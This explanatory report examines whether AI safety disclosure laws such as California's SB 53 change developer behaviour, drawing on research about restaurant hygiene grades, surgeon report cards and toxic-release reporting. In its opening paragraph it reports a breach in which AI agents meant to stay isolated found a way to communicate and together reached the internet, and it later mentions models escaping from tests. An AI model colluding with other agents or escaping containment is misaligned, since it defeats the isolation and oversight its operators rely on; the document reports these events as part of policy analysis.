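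In the United States, a confidential report to one state might not reach another that needs it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, September 2026) proposes sharing reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another but found a way to communicate, then worked together to reach the internet.

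The proposal would be quicker than waiting for Congress, and it would let states with few AI experts benefit from the work of those with more. But each additional office that receives a report is another place it could leak from, so New York would need to send the most sensitive details only to states that can protect them. Sharing might also be one-sided, because SB 53 limits who may read California's summaries of internal risks, which could prevent California from sending New York the same kind of information in return.

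## Does disclosure change what developers do?

Publishing a worrying test result makes a model safer only if somebody reads it, understands it and gives the developer a reason to change. Disclosure rules have sometimes worked this way in other industries, although the best-known success is now in doubt. AI developers have published more when outsiders pressed them to, but there is little evidence so far that disclosing more has made them more careful.

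### The action cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined 18 disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to company accounts, to find out why some work and others fail. They describe a chain of events that they call the action cycle:

- an organisation releases information;
- the intended readers notice and understand it;
- some of them act differently, for example by buying from someone else;
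- the organisation notices and changes what it does.

The cycle can break at any point, and it can also be completed without achieving the policy's goal. For example, nutrition labels might lead shoppers to choose biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, and manufacturers might respond by making more of them. The labels would then have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease, so Fung and colleagues would say that the policy had effects but was not effective.

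People have limited time, so they use new information only if it helps them get something they want, reaches them when they are deciding, and is easy to understand. American employers must give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals. Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of the information on the sheets. Even a worker who understood everything might struggle to change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

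Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure requirement before anyone has read the information. After Congress required factories to report their toxic releases, manufacturers promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, according to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004). Total releases of harmful chemicals then fell, but some manufacturers may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic, and others only changed how they made their estimates.

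### Where the cycle could break for AI

The law now requires large developers to disclose some information, but outsiders still depend heavily on companies to recognise and report their own failures. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026.

Few customers will read a 319-page system card, but specialists can read it for them. Stanford's index and the Future of Life Institute's grades give customers a rating of AI companies, roughly like the hygiene grade in a restaurant's window. Unlike health inspectors, however, the raters mostly rely on what the companies publish and can't inspect their operations.

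The weakest point is probably how customers respond. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window can eat next door and avoid food poisoning. A customer who leaves an AI company because its safeguards against biological weapons are poor gets almost no protection, since everyone else can still use the model, and may have to give up a better or cheaper product. Customers therefore have good reason to care about errors and privacy, but much less reason to choose a developer for its safeguards against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

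Regulators, legislators, insurers and employees can act on the public's behalf, but California's SB 53 does not let the state's Attorney General sue a developer merely because its safeguards are weak.

Finally, the developer may respond by weakening the promise that critics accuse it of breaking, or by no longer looking for problems, instead of improving its safeguards. Several companies have weakened their published safety pledges even though anyone could compare the old and new versions.

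### Seeing without being able to act

Some scholars doubt that transparency can do what its supporters expect. In Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing*, a widely cited critique of calls to open up algorithms, they list ten limits of the ideal. Several bear directly on AI developers:

- people may see wrongdoing and have no power to stop it;
- a company can hide an important fact among thousands of unimportant ones;
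- readers may see a system's parts without understanding how it behaves;
- a system can change after the company describes it.

The lack of power is the most serious of these. Public shame works only on those who have something to lose from it. Ananny and Crawford cite data brokers as an industry that has so far withstood demands for transparency. They warn that exposing corruption without stopping it may just make people more cynical.

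"Seeing without Knowing", a 2018 paper by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, recommends examining the people and institutions around the software as well as the code. This is a strong objection to a law that only makes companies publish code. It is a weaker objection to disclosure about a developer's operations, which can tell outsiders who approves a release and how staff monitor a model. But more disclosure of either kind cannot give outsiders the power to make a developer change what it does.

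Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw in software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The code was public and the businesses using it badly wanted it to be secure, but no one identified the flaw for two and a half years. Outsiders eventually found it, which would have been harder if the code had been secret.

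*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a computer makes decisions fairly. When a system learns from data, the code shows how it learns but not the rule it ends up with. Readers also can't tell from published code whether anyone used it in a particular case. If an agency published a program that chooses lottery winners at random, an official could run it repeatedly until a friend won, and nobody could tell from the code.

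They propose designing systems so that someone can check them later. Before the draw, the agency could publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides the rule, but the agency cannot swap the rule without being caught. With another technique, a zero-knowledge proof, the agency can prove to outsiders that it applied the sealed rule without revealing it.

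An AI developer could use a commitment to fix the limit for a dangerous-capability test before running it, then let an auditor confirm that nobody changed the limit after seeing the score. This would partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint that outsiders can't tell what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. But it would not show that the limit was sensible, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule.

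Outsiders can still ask a developer to justify a model it calls a black box because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, choosing a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, goes further and argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. This is hard to accept for individual outputs of today's largest models, but a company can still explain what it built the model for, how it tested it and why it thought the results were good enough.

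The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest attack on mandated disclosure. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book, that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The typical example is the long list of terms that people accept online without reading. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to decide which problems need real regulation and then work out what kind would help.

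The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that these critics overreach by ignoring many cases where disclosure seems to work. Their criticism is most convincing when disclosure gives ordinary people a mass of detail about an unfamiliar choice. It applies well to a consumer reading a system card, but much less to an auditor or regulator, whose job is to read such documents.

### Evidence from restaurants

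In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window, starting in January 1998. Cities within the county could decide whether to make display compulsory, and some took months to do so.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that disclosing restaurants' hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5% and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Hygiene had previously made no difference to a restaurant's revenue, but after disclosure an A brought in 5% more than a B.

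The study used records of every inspection in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998, and tax data on individual restaurants' revenue. To estimate the effect on health, it compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders that clean kitchens would not prevent. The health result mattered because inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away, which would raise scores without keeping diners out of hospital.

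The Los Angeles restaurant grades became the classic case for simple disclosure rules. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grades, and *Full Disclosure* treats the Los Angeles system as a model. But the reported health benefit has not held up well.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. They found that Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before Los Angeles introduced the grades, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

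They also corrected the statistical model and added campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning. In one version covering the original years, the estimated fall in admissions under compulsory display shrank to about 10%. The margin of error ran from a fall of roughly 23% to a rise of 6%, so it remains uncertain from these data whether the grades reduced admissions, though they may have.

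In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, their reply to a paper of the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their finding that illness in Los Angeles fell compared with the rest of California. They accept that the difference is not statistically significant when they compare Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. If nearby restaurants also became cleaner, that comparison could hide a real benefit, but the end of the outbreak would explain the same pattern.

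Ho and colleagues did not re-examine or dispute the effects on inspection scores and revenue. Without the health result, however, it is harder to tell whether scores rose because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project, whose founders wrote *Full Disclosure*, reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time and cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego.

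### Evidence from heart surgery

Report cards on heart surgeons show that disclosure can do harm. New York began publishing death rates for bypass operations in 1990, and Pennsylvania in 1992, so that patients could choose better hospitals and doctors would try to improve.

A surgeon can also lower the death rate by refusing the most dangerous cases. If a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 2% risk of dying and 20 with a 15% risk, on average 4.6 of the 100 will die. Turning away the 20 sickest lowers the average death rate to 2% without improving anyone's care. Statisticians can adjust the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can often see warning signs that are missing from the data.

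*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national data on elderly Medicare patients at risk of heart surgery to study the effects of the report cards in the two states. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also led doctors and hospitals to select which patients they treated. Overall, care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. According to a University of Bristol summary, hospitals gave severely ill patients fewer bypass operations and more often used less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

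Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run. They leave open whether surgeons' skills later improved enough to offset that loss.

### What carries over to AI

| Disclosure | Who measures | Who can act on it | How to look better without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Diners | Benefit from a lenient inspector |
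| Surgeons' report cards | The state, using hospital data | Patients, doctors and insurers | Turn away the sickest patients |
| Toxic releases | The companies | Communities, campaigners and regulators | Switch to unlisted chemicals or change the estimates |
| AI safety reports | Mostly the companies | Business customers, regulators and legislators | Run easier tests, or fewer |

The lesson from heart surgery applies to AI. A developer that works hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities will probably report more alarming results than one that barely tries. If customers and journalists then punish the company with the worst results, they give every company a reason to test less thoroughly. Readers need to know how much effort went into each test before comparing scores, and someone other than the developer should set minimum testing requirements.

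County inspectors also visited restaurants before grading them, whereas most AI disclosures lack this kind of outside check. A developer's safety report is largely an assessment of its own systems. Companies also measure their own toxic releases, but a tonne of a listed chemical is much easier to define than a dangerous ability in an AI system.

It will also be hard to find out whether disclosure laws prevent AI disasters. When Ho and colleagues were designing a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that the trial might easily miss even a 20% fall. AI catastrophes should be far rarer than food poisoning, so several years without one would be very weak evidence that SB 53 works. Researchers will have to study things that happen more often, such as how quickly developers fix known flaws, how often models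 escape from tests, and whether bad results delay a release.

### Evidence from AI developers

The clearest effect of disclosure so far is that AI developers disclose more. Companies revealed new information for Stanford's 2024 index, though the researchers could not legally require it. They seem to have responded to the prospect of a public score, or simply to being asked.

The effect did not last everywhere. In 2025, participation fell and some companies withdrew disclosures. Stanford HAI describes three clusters of scores that year, at around 75, 35 and 15. The companies at the bottom would have more reason to catch up if customers or investors strongly rewarded openness.

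Unwelcome publicity has also changed what companies do. OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements after the Vox report, and published its framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour 12 days after the report on the German wiki. But outsiders exposed both problems, and OpenAI changed its contracts and reporting rules, which are easier to change than how it builds and tests models.

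There is even less evidence about the effects of the new laws. SB 53 helped to produce OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but no public study seems to have traced a stronger safeguard or a delayed release to the law. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, the company promised to clarify the wording but did not promise to add the disputed safeguards. Two old Stable Diffusion models were retired partly because of the EU's AI Act, but this is weak evidence of how developers treat their most capable models.

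SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to conclude that it has failed. Its effects will also be difficult to isolate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes American states as laboratories of democracy that are trying out different approaches to AI, but a frontier developer probably won't build one set of safeguards for Illinois and another for Texas. Comparing states would therefore probably reveal less than Jin and Leslie's comparison of restaurants in Los Angeles with those elsewhere. The Hugging Face breach also put pressure on all developers in the law's first year, including those the law didn't cover.

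Researchers could still compare the specific promises in each company's documents from before and after January 2026 and count how many became more precise, how many disappeared and how many the company kept. If large developers now publish documentation on time for models above the compute threshold but still late for smaller models, the law would be a likely reason for the difference.

### Disclosure first, or duties as well?

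Supporters of SB 53's approach think governments don't yet know enough to write good safety rules, so they should start with disclosure. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment and for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. It argues that AI still lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, and that companies' reports will help legislators write better laws later. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, also defends disclosure as the right first rule for a fast-changing technology.

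In its criticism of SB 53, Reason Foundation reports that the efficiency of AI algorithms often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train could be matched in four years with an eighth of that amount, and SB 53 would not cover the new model. A detailed list of required safeguards could become outdated just as quickly, but the example shows that a disclosure law needs frequent updates too.

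Others think developers should have to meet a safety standard as well as describe their precautions. After the Hugging Face breach, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener considered it a mistake to give up SB 1047, his vetoed bill, which included a duty of reasonable care. The September Senate draft also includes such a duty.

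There are several versions of this position:

- Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants compulsory vetting to determine whether a frontier model is safe to release.
- ARI (2026) wants the government to set binding standards, update them on a fixed schedule and penalise companies that fall short. It would keep disclosure and use accredited verifiers, but leave the government in charge.
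- An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, calls the state transparency laws progress but backs independent organisations to verify what developers do.

Both sides want disclosure but disagree about whether a company should remain free to decide how to respond to bad news. Fung and colleagues' 2004 paper explains that a safety standard specifies what a company must do, while a disclosure rule leaves the company to interpret the public's reaction and choose its own response.

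They disagree partly because they have different views of what regulators can know. If nobody can yet say which safeguards are adequate, a compulsory standard might force companies to spend money on the wrong ones. A duty of care partly avoids this problem because legislators need not list the safeguards in advance. A court could ask what a reasonable developer would have done, and competitors' published frameworks would help it decide. But companies would not know exactly what the law required until courts had decided some cases, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late to protect the victims.

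They also disagree about how much harm waiting could do. Learning from demonstrated risks works well if the first failures are small. The Hugging Face breach was serious, but it reportedly killed nobody, and legislators could learn from it. Anyone who thinks the next failure could kill thousands of people has a strong reason to support requiring precautions before the evidence is complete. More reports about past incidents may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides make different guesses about a kind of accident that has not happened yet.

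Finally, they differ in how much they trust companies and officials. SB 53 is narrow partly because of political compromise. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. This is a reason to doubt that legislators chose disclosure only because they knew too little to do more, though it does not prove that the remaining law is wrong.

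Giving officials more power would not necessarily make AI development more transparent. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, officials could influence which models are released to the public without disclosing the standard they applied.

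Evidence from other industries favours disclosure more as a way for governments to learn than as a substitute for safety rules. Governments can start collecting information before they know what to require, but they have little reason to expect that publicity alone will make a developer accept a costly delay. Reason Foundation warns that SB 53's reports could become a formality, with companies filing quarterly summaries that nobody uses. It accepts that this might push legislators towards "heavier tools". California's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, will be an early chance to see whether officials are learning anything they can act on.
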